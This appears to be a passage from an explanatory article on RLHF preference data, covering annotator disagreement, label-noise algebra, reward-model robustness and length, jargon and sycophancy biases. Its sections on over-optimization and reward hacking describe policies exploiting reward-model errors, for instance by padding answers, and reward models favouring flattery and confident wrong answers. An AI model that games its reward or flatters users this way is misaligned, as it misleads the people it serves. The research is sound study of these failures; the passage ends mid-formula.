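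"Diverging Preferences: When do Annotators Disagree and do Models Know?" counts a pair of answers as diverging if annotators preferred different answers and at least one had more than a slight preference. This was true of 39 percent of pairs in MultiPref and 24 percent in HelpSteer2. In 11 percent of all MultiPref pairs and 15 percent of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each answer had at least one annotator who thought it significantly better.

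These shares alone don't rule out random error. Four annotators who each independently make a mistake 10 percent of the time would disagree on 34 percent of pairs. The case against random error depends on what the researchers found when they read the pairs. They developed a list of causes from 100 diverging pairs in each dataset, and three of them then independently classified another 50 pairs from each dataset. The table shows how often each cause appeared. The columns add up to more than 100 percent because disagreement on a pair can have several causes.

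| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear task | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal over safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal over the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Two kinds of refusal | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

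Many of the examples have no obvious right answer. One user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift and got one reply of 356 words and another of 53. Another user told the model to pretend to be a database server. One reply described the server in the first person and the other displayed a command prompt, both reasonable readings of the request. Disagreements about refusals were common in MultiPref, which includes prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data. For example, one user wanted ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government, and one model helped while the other declined.

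Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual taste rather than annotators' mistakes, with more than 75 percent influenced by factors such as length, complexity or an unclear prompt. The examples support this, but the categories describe how two answers differ, not why a particular annotator chose one. Most pairs of answers differ in length, so a disagreement caused by a careless choice would look the same as one caused by a preference about length. The researchers agreed only moderately on the causes, with a kappa of about 0.6. Some of the disagreements in their table may also come from mistakes, since one annotator may notice a fault in an answer that another misses.

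### How reward models score contested pairs

A reward model should give two answers similar scores when people are divided over them. To test whether reward models do this, Zhang and colleagues trained several based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, some on the majority label for each pair and others on every annotator's label separately. They then evaluated the models on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset.

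The reward models gave contested pairs score gaps similar to those for pairs on which people agreed. The researchers also tested whether a small gap could identify a contested pair, using a measure that is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection. Their Bradley-Terry models scored between 0.438 and 0.489, slightly worse than guessing. Training the MultiPref model on every label made it less confident in general, but its score gaps still didn't identify the contested pairs. On pairs with high agreement, the average probability it gave the preferred answer fell from 0.79 to 0.67.

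A reward model trained on HelpSteer2's averaged ratings scored the two answers an average of 1.57 apart when annotators agreed on the better one, 1.22 apart when they were divided, and 0.86 apart when most of them called it a tie. The gap for contested pairs was therefore about halfway between those for clear preferences and ties.

Zhang and colleagues also trained models that predict a spread of rewards for each answer. These did better at finding contested pairs, scoring 0.58 to 0.65, and the best of them on MultiPref predicted individual preferences as accurately as the ordinary models did. So the data contain some weak information about disagreement, but a single score per answer doesn't capture it. AI judges have a similar problem. One that could declare ties named a winner in 73.8 percent of contested MultiPref pairs and 73.1 percent of pairs with high agreement.

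### Automated estimates of mislabeled data

Few datasets have several annotators per pair, so some researchers estimate error rates with software instead. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) ran the open-source tool Cleanlab on five public datasets, then tested a training method that leaves out suspect labels.

| Dataset | Annotators | Items | Estimated error rate |
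|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 47.77% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 38.97% |
| UltraFeedback | AI | 97,816 | 6.09% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.58% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI | 118,251 | 1.44% |

Cleanlab looks for labels that contradict a classifier's predictions on data held out from training, without using a set of known correct labels. For each possible label, it averages the probability the classifier gives that label on items that carry it. In its basic form, it flags an item when the classifier gives a different label a probability at or above that label's average. Suppose the classifier gives "bad" an average probability of 0.7 on items labeled bad. If it gives "bad" a probability of 0.75 on an item labeled good, Cleanlab flags that item.

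A flag therefore means that a label is hard to predict from the rest of the data. The annotator may have made a mistake or have a minority taste, the two responses may be about equally good, or the classifier may be wrong. A classifier that couldn't predict the labels at all would contradict about half of them. The rate for SHP, which infers preferences from votes on Reddit comments, is close to that, but this doesn't mean that nearly half of its labels are false.

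Another problem is that Pan and colleagues probably split each HH-RLHF pair and had the tool judge the answers one at a time, since the number of items is about twice the 162,000 comparisons that Anthropic described. A good answer that lost to an excellent one would then be labeled "rejected", and the tool might well contradict that label because it never saw the better answer.

The two datasets with the highest rates in the table consist of binary choices, while the other three include scores for single answers. But the datasets differ in too many other ways for the table to show that binary labels cause errors. For example, *HelpSteer* (2023) used about 200 annotators with detailed guidelines and examples, had at least two people review every annotation, and removed any that fell short. Anthropic gave its crowdworkers much more freedom.

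A low rate doesn't prove that the labels are accurate either. UltraFeedback's labels came from GPT-4, and Wang, Zeng and colleagues point out that GPT-4 tends to prefer its own answers and those of similar models. A classifier can learn a consistent bias like this, and then it won't flag the labels that reflect it.

### Labels with no stable preference behind them

Besides making mistakes and having different tastes, annotators may disagree because some have no real opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that this is common when annotators judge questions of value. They draw on survey research going back to the 1960s, which found that many people gave almost unrelated answers to the same political question when asked again months later.

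The researchers distinguish four kinds of response. A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no preference and responds only because the task requires it. A constructed preference is one that the person forms on the spot from whatever seems important, so it may change with the wording. A measurement artifact comes from a failure of the task, for instance when someone misunderstands the instructions. A genuine preference is a real attitude, though it may be weak. The researchers would give non-attitudes little or no weight, ask better questions to reduce constructed preferences, and repair the task or screen annotators to address artifacts. They recommend methods that represent differences between people only for genuine preferences.

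Their evidence comes from PRISM, a dataset of chatbot conversations in which people rated replies on a 100-point scale. They found 44 cases in which one person's ratings of the same reply to the same prompt differed by at least 15 points. They classified 25 of these as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 once and 54 another time, perhaps because such an answer can seem either balanced or evasive.

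PluriHarms, which asked people to rate how harmful prompts are, compared each person's ratings of differently worded prompts with the same meaning. The ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7 percent of 281 cases. One annotator rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

These examples show that some ratings are unstable, but not how many preference labels are unstable. The 25 non-attitudes came from cases selected for being inconsistent, and the researchers identified them largely by content, on the view that nobody has a real preference about a routine greeting. The wording test used only three pairs of equivalent prompts. Ratings can also change while choices stay the same, since someone who rates a greeting 10 one day and 100 the next might still always prefer it to a rude reply.

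Ghafouri and colleagues consider the objection that noise models can already handle unstable answers. For example, if someone chooses A in 75 percent of contexts, a reward model can treat that as a weak preference. They accept this for many constructed preferences, but say it fails when people have no preference or when their choices depend on features such as wording or the order of the answers. The absence of a preference seems the lesser problem, because random choices between two answers would average out to a reward gap of zero, which is correct. Choices that depend on wording or order would not average out.

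The researchers argue that inconsistent annotators are not simply inattentive, because inconsistency persisted among people who passed attention checks, and personal characteristics such as demographics and political views explained almost none of it. They also found that the more consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators rated prompts 13.19 points more harmful on average, and that removing the most inconsistent people reversed the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of prompts. Part of this may come from the scale itself, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

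They also acknowledge that checking every label would cost too much, and suggest repeating a small subset of items. They leave open how common the problem is in ordinary preference data and whether removing inconsistent annotators would improve a reward model.

### Mistakes, indifference and real differences

A binary label looks the same whether the annotator made a mistake, didn't care, or has a preference that others don't share. Asking the same person again can help distinguish these cases, because people should repeat a settled preference but often won't repeat a slip or a random choice. In the three-day retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants preferred the same answer again in 73.9 percent of cases where they had first called it much better, and in 58.6 percent where they had called it slightly better. These figures come from just 46 and 29 comparisons, so the difference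 could be due to chance, but it fits what Pan and colleagues call instance-dependent noise, in which errors are more common on hard or ambiguous pairs.

Mistakes and indifference both make choices unstable, so repeating a comparison can't separate them, but a tie option can. Where MultiPref offered one, annotators used it in 26.3 percent of their judgments. HelpSteer2 left it out of the direct comparisons to make annotators look harder for differences. This worked to some extent, since annotators still showed a consistent preference 45.5 percent of the time when two answers had the same helpfulness score. But 22 percent of all pairs had an average preference near zero, often because two people slightly preferred one answer and a third slightly preferred the other. Some of these annotators may have been indifferent but had no way to say so.

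Annotators' mistakes can also be systematic. In an early version of Anthropic's harmlessness task, crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful replies but had to choose the least harmful one, which was confusing and often led to errors. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that stress could push many annotators' choices in the same direction, but they have only planned a test of this so far.

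Annotators' preferences differ even when they are careful and the instructions are clear. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which had people verify preference data under a structured protocol, found some preferences "inherently ill-defined or non-universal". If 60 percent of people want a short answer and 40 percent want a long one, collecting more labels will measure that split more precisely, but developers still have to decide whether the model should follow the majority or adapt to each user.

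## What random labelling errors do to a reward model

If annotators disagree only because they make random mistakes, a reward model can still learn which answer is better, within limits, because the mistakes cancel out as labels accumulate. But they don't cancel out in its estimate of how much better that answer is, and more data of the same kind doesn't help.

### When every label has the same chance of error

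Let p be the share of people who really prefer answer A to answer B, and suppose that a slip reverses each label with probability e. The data record a win for A if the annotator prefers A and makes no slip, or prefers B and slips. Adding the two cases gives

recorded share = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = (1 − 2e)p + e.

The table shows the result when a quarter of the labels are wrong (e = 0.25). Each gap is the difference in reward that corresponds to a share under the Bradley-Terry model.

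| True share preferring A | True gap | Recorded share | Recorded gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.20 | 52.5% | 0.10 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 65.0% | 0.62 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 74.5% | 1.07 |
| 99.9% | 6.91 | 74.95% | 1.10 |

Subtracting one half from both sides of the formula shows why the order survives:

recorded share − ½ = (1 − 2e)(p − ½).

As long as the error rate e is below 0.5, the factor 1 − 2e is positive, so the answer that most people prefer still wins most of its recorded comparisons, and a larger true majority still produces a larger recorded one. At e = 0.5 the factor is zero and the labels contain no information, and above 0.5 the order reverses.

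When 25 percent of labels are flipped at random, small reward gaps shrink by half and large ones cannot exceed about 1.10, because even a unanimously preferred response wins only 75 percent of the recorded comparisons. Collecting more labels gives a more precise estimate of the shrunken gap but does not restore the original. Christiano and colleagues' allowance for random answers is equivalent to the same formula with an error rate, e, of 5 percent.

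In the idealized version of RLHF, training should multiply the odds of the better answer in the 99 percent pair by 99. With a quarter of the labels wrong, it multiplies them by only 2.9. A developer could compensate by letting the policy move further from its starting point, but no single setting works for every pair, because the reward gap would have to be multiplied by 2.2 for the 80 percent pair and by 4.3 for the 99 percent pair.

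The recorded shares also no longer fit the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose the true reward gap is 2 points between A and B and 2 between B and C, so A leads C by 4. If a quarter of the labels are wrong, the recorded gaps become 0.80, 0.80 and 1.05. No three rewards can match all of these, because the first two gaps imply that A leads C by 1.60, so the trained rewards can only approximate them.

### When the error rate varies between pairs

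Annotators make more mistakes on hard pairs than on easy ones. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) models this in two steps. The annotator's intended choice follows the Bradley-Terry model, and then something such as distraction or tampering may reverse the label. The probability of a reversal depends on the content and on how the two answers compare. The formula above still applies, but each pair now has its own value of e.

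Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, studied random labelling errors in tasks with two possible labels. They showed that the best rule for predicting the noisy labels is also the best rule for predicting the clean ones if the error rate is below one half for every example and doesn't depend on which label is correct. A model that comes close to the best rule on noisy data will therefore be close on clean data, although the guarantee weakens as errors become more common. If the worst error rate is 45 percent, the number of mistakes the model makes beyond those of the best rule can be up to ten times higher on clean labels than on noisy ones. The result also assumes plenty of data and a model flexible enough to represent the best rule.

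Random labelling errors can change the order of preference strengths more easily than they change which answer wins. Suppose 90 percent of people prefer the better of two technical answers, but the answers are so hard to check that 40 percent of the labels are wrong. The better answer then wins 58 percent of the recorded labels. On an easy pair, 70 percent prefer the better answer and 5 percent of the labels are wrong, so it wins 68 percent. Both winners are correct, but the weaker preference now looks stronger. Menon and colleagues prove that the order is preserved if, among other conditions, errors become steadily rarer as the true preference becomes clearer. The technical pair breaks this condition because people who understand the answers clearly prefer the better one, but others struggle to identify it.

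If the error rate on the technical pair rises to 60 percent, the better answer gets only 42 percent of the recorded wins, and the reward model learns to prefer the worse one. Extra labels strengthen that preference. The dataset as a whole may still look good. If 90 percent of pairs have an error rate of 5 percent and the other 10 percent have an error rate of 60 percent, the overall rate is 10.5 percent.

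Carelessness alone can't produce an error rate of 60 percent. An annotator who guesses is wrong half the time, so a group can do worse than that only if something misleads most of its members in the same direction, such as a fluent answer that gives the wrong dose. Label noise then becomes systematic bias, which can't be detected from the labels alone because a dataset in which people mistakenly chose the fluent answer looks exactly like one in which they really preferred it. Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, prove a general form of this limit. Without some clean labels or strong assumptions about the data, no method can guarantee an error below a level proportional to the average noise rate. Menon and colleagues' condition that every error rate stays below one half is one such assumption.

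### Finite data and memorized mistakes

Random labelling errors make a finite dataset effectively smaller. An error rate of e multiplies the recorded majority's margin by 1 − 2e, so detecting the majority takes 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels. This is 4 times as many at an error rate of 25 percent, 25 times at 40 percent and 100 times at 45 percent.

A large network can also learn individual mistakes. If a reward model already scores A 4 points above B, a correct label produces a gradient of only 0.02 on that gap, while a reversed label produces one of 0.98 in the wrong direction. Over many similar pairs, these gradients balance at a smaller gap than correct labels alone would give. But most pairs are labelled only once, and a model with enough parameters can reduce its loss on a mislabelled pair by attaching reward to a detail found in no other training pair. The model is then confidently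 wrong about that pair, and it may also give undeserved scores to new answers that share the detail.

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, measured how much a reward model's prediction for a pair depends on having trained on that pair. They trained the same one-billion-parameter model separately on each of 25 random subsets of a dataset, with each pair in 20 subsets and missing from 5. Their measure is the difference between the average probability that models trained on the pair gave the recorded choice and the average that the other models gave it. They did this for two datasets, PRISM and Community, which together contain about 195,000 pairs.

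The models did better on the vast majority of pairs after seeing them. Strongly memorized pairs were rare, and in PRISM they were often exceptions to a pattern, such as a one-word reply that had beaten a longer one. The models learned these exceptions individually and still scored longer answers higher in pairs they hadn't seen. Verhoeven and colleagues didn't reverse any labels, but a reversed label will often look like such an exception, so a model could plausibly store it in the same way. They also found that models memorized pairs with a large difference in user ratings more than close ones, which they consider a waste of capacity. In PRISM, this may come partly from the loss function, which used the size of the rating difference.

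Reward models don't memorize all their training labels, though. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) trained ten reward models on the same preferences in different random orders and averaged their score gaps for each pair. For some pairs the average was negative, meaning the models on average still scored the rejected answer higher after training on the opposite label. The paper treats these labels as probably wrong and concludes that the correct majority partly protects a model from them.

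### Ranking accuracy holds up well

If moderate noise leaves the order of answers intact, it should have little effect on tests that only check order. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, tested this by reversing a growing share of the labels in four public datasets and training four kinds of reward model, with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. Accuracy on held-out pairs stayed roughly level until 30 to 40 percent of the labels were reversed. Accuracy on RewardBench did too, though most of the models started with scores too low on its reasoning and harder chat questions to show a decline. The table shows how much of its best accuracy each model kept with 30 percent of the labels reversed.

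| Dataset | Opt-350m | TinyLlama-1B | Llama2-7B | Llama2-7B-chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 88.6% | 90.1% | 78.9% | 92.7% |
| UltraFeedback | 95.0% | 95.4% | 93.3% | 93.6% |
| Chatbot Arena | 94.9% | 95.4% | 94.6% | 92.4% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 92.6% | 94.4% | 84.9% | 90.7% |

These figures make the models look more robust than they are, because random guessing gives 50 percent accuracy. A reward model whose best accuracy is 70 percent would still score 66.5 percent if it kept 95 percent of that accuracy, preserving most of its advantage over chance. If it kept only 78.9 percent, as Llama2-7B did on HH-RLHF, it would score about 55 percent and lose roughly three quarters of that advantage.

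As Shen and colleagues reversed more labels, the probability the models assigned to the better answer moved toward 0.5, as expected from the algebra. For UltraFeedback, the expected calibration error (the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy) fell from 0.183 with the original labels to 0.086 with 30 percent reversed. The original model was presumably overconfident and noise made it less confident, so the lower error is not a sign of better judgment. Shen and colleagues point out that a model that always predicts 50 percent would have no calibration error.

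A reward model trained on graded labels was similarly resilient in *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), scoring 0.804 on RewardBench with a quarter of its labels randomized and 0.757 with half randomized.

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) measured both ranking accuracy and score gaps on the HH-RLHF dataset, using two reward models, DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2 (2 billion). Reversing 10 percent of the labels lowered DeBERTa's accuracy by 0.9 percentage points, and reversing 30 percent lowered it by 4.5. The average score gap shrank much faster, and Wu estimates that it halved with 16 percent of the labels reversed for DeBERTa and 33 percent for Gemma. By the algebra, small gaps should halve at 25 percent, between the two estimates. Wu notes that the dataset probably already contains 10 to 15 percent errors. If 15 percent of the labels are already wrong, reversing 30 percent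 brings the total error rate to 36 percent, so these models tolerate more noise than the experiment added.

Confident errors did not become more common in Wu's experiment, but the models trained on the data for only one pass, so they had little chance to memorize individual labels.

Wu then reversed the labels on either the 30 percent of pairs with the widest score gaps or the 30 percent with the narrowest. Reversing the narrow ones did far more damage: DeBERTa's preferences differed from the original model's on 40 percent of test pairs, compared with 23 percent after reversing the wide ones and 20 percent after reversing labels at random. Wu concludes that errors on ambiguous pairs are especially harmful. This is hard to reconcile with the algebra, because the label on a near tie is already close to random, whereas reversing the clearest labels should mislead the model more. *Two Minds Better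 Than One* (2025) found, as the algebra would suggest, that reward models learn more from pairs with a robust preference than from ambiguous ones. Wu's result held for both reward models, so it is unlikely to be chance, but it may depend on how the experiment sorted the pairs.

In theory, too, ranking can withstand a lot of noise if the data are clear enough. In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, Im and Li (2025) analyze DPO and related methods over a limited number of training steps. They assume that the language model's internal representations of the examples form two clusters, one for each correct choice. If the clusters are compact and far apart, the share of new pairs that the trained model ranks wrongly stays close to zero until the labelling error rate approaches one half. If the clusters overlap, keeping ranking errors low takes many more examples,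 and the number grows with the same factor of 1/(1 − 2e)².

Im and Li tested this on Llama-3.1-8B with two sets of statements about AI behavior. The model's representations of the two kinds of example were more than three times as far apart in one set as in the other, and on that set its accuracy withstood a higher rate of labelling errors. Separation also depends on the model. An instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B separated the examples better and was more robust, while a smaller model was less robust. These experiments train a policy but measure only whether it ranks the preferred response higher, not how the errors affect the answers it writes.

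### Optimizing a noisy reward

Optimizing answers against a reward model exposes weaknesses that ranking tests miss. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues studied over-optimization, in which the policy's score on the reward model keeps rising while the real quality of its answers falls. To measure real quality cheaply, they used a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human judges. They used it to label pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts, then trained much smaller reward models on those labels, with either none or 25 percent of them reversed. They then used the small models to choose the best of up to 12,500 answers, or to train a policy with reinforcement learning, and graded the results with the large model.

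The experiment used a 25 percent error rate because human annotators often disagree about that much. But two annotators who are each independently wrong 25 percent of the time would disagree on 37.5 percent of pairs, so the experiment represents a noisier dataset than most. That much noise is still plausible, since the disagreement rate in HH-RLHF was about as high.

Noise isn't the only cause of over-optimization, since some reward models led to it even with perfect labels. But in best-of-N the effect was hard to see without noise, which is partly why Coste and colleagues added the noise. A later study with the same setup, *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), compared reward models trained with and without noise on 10,000 to 80,000 examples. Over-optimization was more pronounced with 25 percent noise, and also when the reward model had less data.

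Coste and colleagues trained groups of five reward models on identical data, changing only the random starting values and the order of the examples. From the start of training, the five models disagreed much more about the policy's answers when the labels were noisy. This would happen if each model fit the labelling mistakes differently, though weaker learning of the real preferences could also contribute. Averaging the five scores prevented over-optimization in best-of-N only when the labels had no added noise. In reinforcement learning with a single reward model trained on noisy labels, preventing over-optimization required a heavy penalty for drifting from the starting policy, which also limited how much the policy improved.

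Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, found a milder effect with DPO. They trained a 770-million-parameter model to summarize posts and hold conversations, and measured its win rate, which is how often a much larger reward model scored its answers above the starting model's. When the error rate was below 30 percent, raising it by 10 percentage points lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40 percent, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Training still improved the model at an error rate of 45 percent, where the win rate was above one half, but made it worse at 50 percent.

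Gao and colleagues compared uniform errors with two other kinds that fall mainly on pairs with a small difference in reward. At the same overall error rate, all three did similar damage. This does not support Wu's finding that errors on close pairs are much worse, but Wu reversed every label in the chosen group. In Gao and colleagues' test, the error rate on close pairs approached one half without exceeding it, so the labels never favoured the wrong order on average.

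### Why the two kinds of test differ

Ranking accuracy and DPO win rates both decline slowly at moderate error rates and steeply near one half. Moderate noise has large effects when a developer searches hard for the highest-scoring answer. These results conflict less than they appear to, because ranking tests and searches sample different answers. A ranking test averages over typical pairs, while best-of-N picks the answer with the highest reward model score, and the highest scores are the most likely to include errors in the answer's favor.

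Suppose one answer in a thousand contains a detail to which the reward model wrongly gives a huge bonus, perhaps because it memorized a reversed label. About 0.2 percent of random pairs include such an answer, so the error can lower ranking accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. If a developer draws four answers and keeps the one with the highest reward, an answer with the detail is chosen about 0.4 percent of the time. With a thousand answers this rises to 63 percent, and with the 12,500 used by Coste and colleagues it happens almost always. Reinforcement learning can increase the effect further, because once the policy produces the detail, training makes it more common.

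Coste and colleagues saw this mismatch in their reward models, even without noise. The model with the highest loss on held-out pairs did not lead to over-optimization, while others with lower losses did. Held-out loss, the usual test of a reward model, therefore didn't predict which models would fail under optimization.

Wu's best-of-N experiment shows how the failure can go unnoticed. Reward models trained on labels with different error rates each selected the best of up to 64 answers, and a model trained on the original labels graded the selections. With half the labels reversed, selection brought no improvement, as the algebra predicts, but the faulty model's own scores still rose with the number of answers. The grader was a clean version of the models being tested, so it probably favored the cleaner ones. Large-scale errors also occur in practice. Wu cites a scoring bug in UltraFeedback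 that affected which answer was preferred in nearly half the examples and was found only months after release, when someone inspected the data by hand.

Noise can also make a reward model rely more on features that are easy to learn. In Wu's experiment, the correlation between an answer's length and its reward rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30 percent of them reversed, although the reversals were unrelated to length. A preference for length can lead a policy to pad its answers. When Coste and colleagues asked a policy trained on a single reward model for the airport closest to Seattle, it named the right one and then wrote a long paragraph repeating that the airport was a major hub and a popular destination.

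## How reward models mistake surface features for quality

A reward model can learn to favor long answers even from labels that contain no errors, though labeling errors can make it rely more on length. The labels record which answer won but not why, so the model can learn to reward any feature that is more common in winning answers. Statisticians call this confounding. The model often learns to reward surface features such as length, formatting or technical vocabulary, which can correlate with quality but are not the same thing.

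### How length takes the credit for accuracy

Suppose annotators always choose the more accurate of two answers, and the more accurate answer is also the longer one in 70 percent of pairs, perhaps because a writer who knows more has more to say. A reward model that used only length would predict 70 percent of the labels correctly. Trained under the Bradley-Terry model, it would give the longer answer a bonus of log(0.7 / 0.3), or about 0.85, even though no annotator chose an answer for its length.

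A reward model that could check every fact would give length no bonus, because accuracy alone would predict every label. Real reward models check facts imperfectly. Suppose a model's check picks the accurate answer 80 percent of the time, and its errors are unrelated to length. The best prediction then adds log(0.8 / 0.2), or 1.39, for the answer that passes the check and 0.85 for the longer answer. The length bonus is as large as before, and more data of the same kind won't shrink it, because length does help predict the labels. On a harder subject, where the check is right only 60 percent of the time, passing it adds only 0.41, so a long answer that fails the check outscores a short one that passes.

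The reward model predicts the labels as well as it can, but its length bonus becomes a problem when a policy trains against it. A policy can learn to write longer answers more easily than it can learn new facts from a reward. In the idealized version of RLHF, a bonus of 0.85 multiplies the odds of the longer of two equally accurate answers by 2.3. Once the policy pads its answers, length no longer predicts accuracy. Annotators comparing these new answers would prefer the longer one only half the time, so the correct bonus would be zero. The reward model still adds 0.85 because its training has finished.

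Length is a weaker clue in real data. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate that always choosing the longer answer matches 57.1 percent of human choices in Chatbot Arena and 57.7 percent in PRISM, which corresponds to a bonus of about 0.3. These figures don't separate answers that won because they were long from longer answers that won for other reasons.

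### Five features tested in isolation

Two answers in a training pair usually differ in many ways, so it is hard to tell which difference a reward model responds to. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) built counterfactual pairs, which are two versions of an answer that differ mainly in one feature. They tested length, structure (lists instead of prose), jargon, vagueness (many broad claims instead of a few specific ones) and sycophancy (agreeing with the user). GPT-4o rewrote an answer to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. Both versions were rewrites, so side effects of rewriting were less likely to bias the comparison.

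For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and four reward models, all trained on the Skywork preference dataset, scored the same pairs. The models scored the longer version higher in 60.1 percent of pairs, while the majority of human judges preferred it in only 33.7 percent. The models scored the version with more jargon higher in 47.5 percent of pairs, and people preferred it in 20.9 percent. The models scored the version with lists higher in 89.5 percent of pairs, but people's preferences were similar.

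Averaged over the five features, a feature's presence correlated at +0.36 with the reward models' preferences and at −0.12 with people's. The models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4 percent of all pairs, and on more than half of the pairs that tested jargon or vagueness.

The human judgments in this comparison are less reliable for some features than for others. Bharadwaj and colleagues' agreement measure counts a unanimous verdict as 1 and a two-to-one verdict as two thirds. Three people choosing at random would score between 71 and 75 percent on it, depending on how often they chose a tie. The judges scored 71.9 percent on length and 74.1 percent on sycophancy, both within that range. As a group they leaned toward shorter answers, but they hardly agreed on which pairs were the exceptions, so a reward model can't be expected to match the majority on every pair. Agreement was higher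 for jargon (77.3 percent), structure (80.7 percent) and vagueness (85.7 percent), although the researchers themselves judged the vagueness pairs.

Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from the Skywork collection to find out whether the training data had taught these preferences. When only one of the two answers used a list, that answer won 65.5 percent of the time. When only one used jargon, that answer won 54.4 percent of the time. Jargon comes closest to the worked example above because, despite this slight advantage in the training data, people rejected it about four times in five when it was the main difference between two answers. Confounding would explain this if experts' answers contain more technical terms and are also more often right. It could also be that different people judged the two sets of pairs and had different tastes.

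Bharadwaj and colleagues conclude that reward models exaggerate small imbalances in their training data, but their results only partly support this. For length and vagueness, the correlation with winning in the training data was close to the correlation with people's judgments of the rewritten pairs. Since people mostly preferred the shorter rewrites, the training labels apparently didn't favor length, yet the reward models did. A high preference rate can also occur without exaggeration. If two answers are otherwise equal, even a tiny bonus for lists makes the one with the list score higher every time.

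### Retraining on counterfactual pairs

Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to break the link between these features and preferred answers. They took training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer. They kept the original labels, so the answer with the feature was always the rejected one. They retrained the reward models on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs per feature, mixing in some ordinary pairs for structure and jargon. The table shows the changes in percentage points, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets.

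| Feature | How often models preferred the feature | How often models disagreed with people |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to +11.0) |
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to +0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to +14.9) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to +6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to +18.7) |

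Retraining clearly brought the models closer to people on vagueness and jargon. For the other three features, the change in disagreement could be due to chance. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the slight increases in disagreement on structure and sycophancy to overcorrection, because the original models had favored these features no more than people did. The new pairs taught the models to penalize lists, which people often want. Average scores on RewardBench hardly changed, which suggests that retraining had few side effects but also means that the scores didn't reflect the improvement.

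A few hundred well-chosen pairs changed what the reward models learned in this experiment, even though every label was binary and annotators gave no reasons for their choices. However, the method requires developers to know in advance which feature to target and in which direction.

### Biases that persist in newer reward models

Developers have known about length bias since the first uses of RLHF on language models, and Singhal and colleagues examined it in detail in 2023. Many developers have since tried to remove it from their training data. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested the results of these efforts on an older OpenAssistant reward model and four recent ones, including the one that led the RewardBench 2 ranking.

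They tested for length bias with school mathematics problems, whose answers are plainly right or wrong. Each problem came with a wrong answer (about 184 words on average), a correct one (about 171) and a padded version of the correct one (about 477). A reward model without length bias should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often, whether or not the correct answer is padded. The last column of the table shows the results for the padded answers after a correction that Fein and colleagues propose.

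| Reward model | Short correct answer beats wrong one | Long correct answer beats wrong one | Long answer, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-V2 Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-V2 Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| Skywork-V2 Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |

The older model failed to distinguish right answers from wrong ones of about the same length, and it usually scored the longer answer higher. All four newer models have the opposite bias and more often score a wrong answer above a correct but padded one. Fein and colleagues think that efforts to remove the old bias overcorrected. The direction of the bias may also depend on the material, because on RewardBench 2 the newer models still tended to score longer answers higher, with correlations between length and score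 of 0.27 to 0.47.

Reward models also give lower scores to answers that express doubt. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of a correct answer, the models' accuracy in ranking it above a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The models preferred wrong answers without this phrase to the same answers with it, so they reward confidence even where doubt would be justified. The order of options in multiple-choice questions also biased the models. The older model favored the last option, and the newer ones favored the first over the last.

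The proposed correction works inside the reward model and needs no retraining. Just before producing its score, the network represents each answer as a long list of numbers, which one can picture as a point in space. Fein and colleagues average these points for padded answers and for short ones, and draw a line from one average to the other. The direction p of this line captures what the network registers about length. If h is the point for a new answer, the correction replaces it with

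h − (p · h) p,

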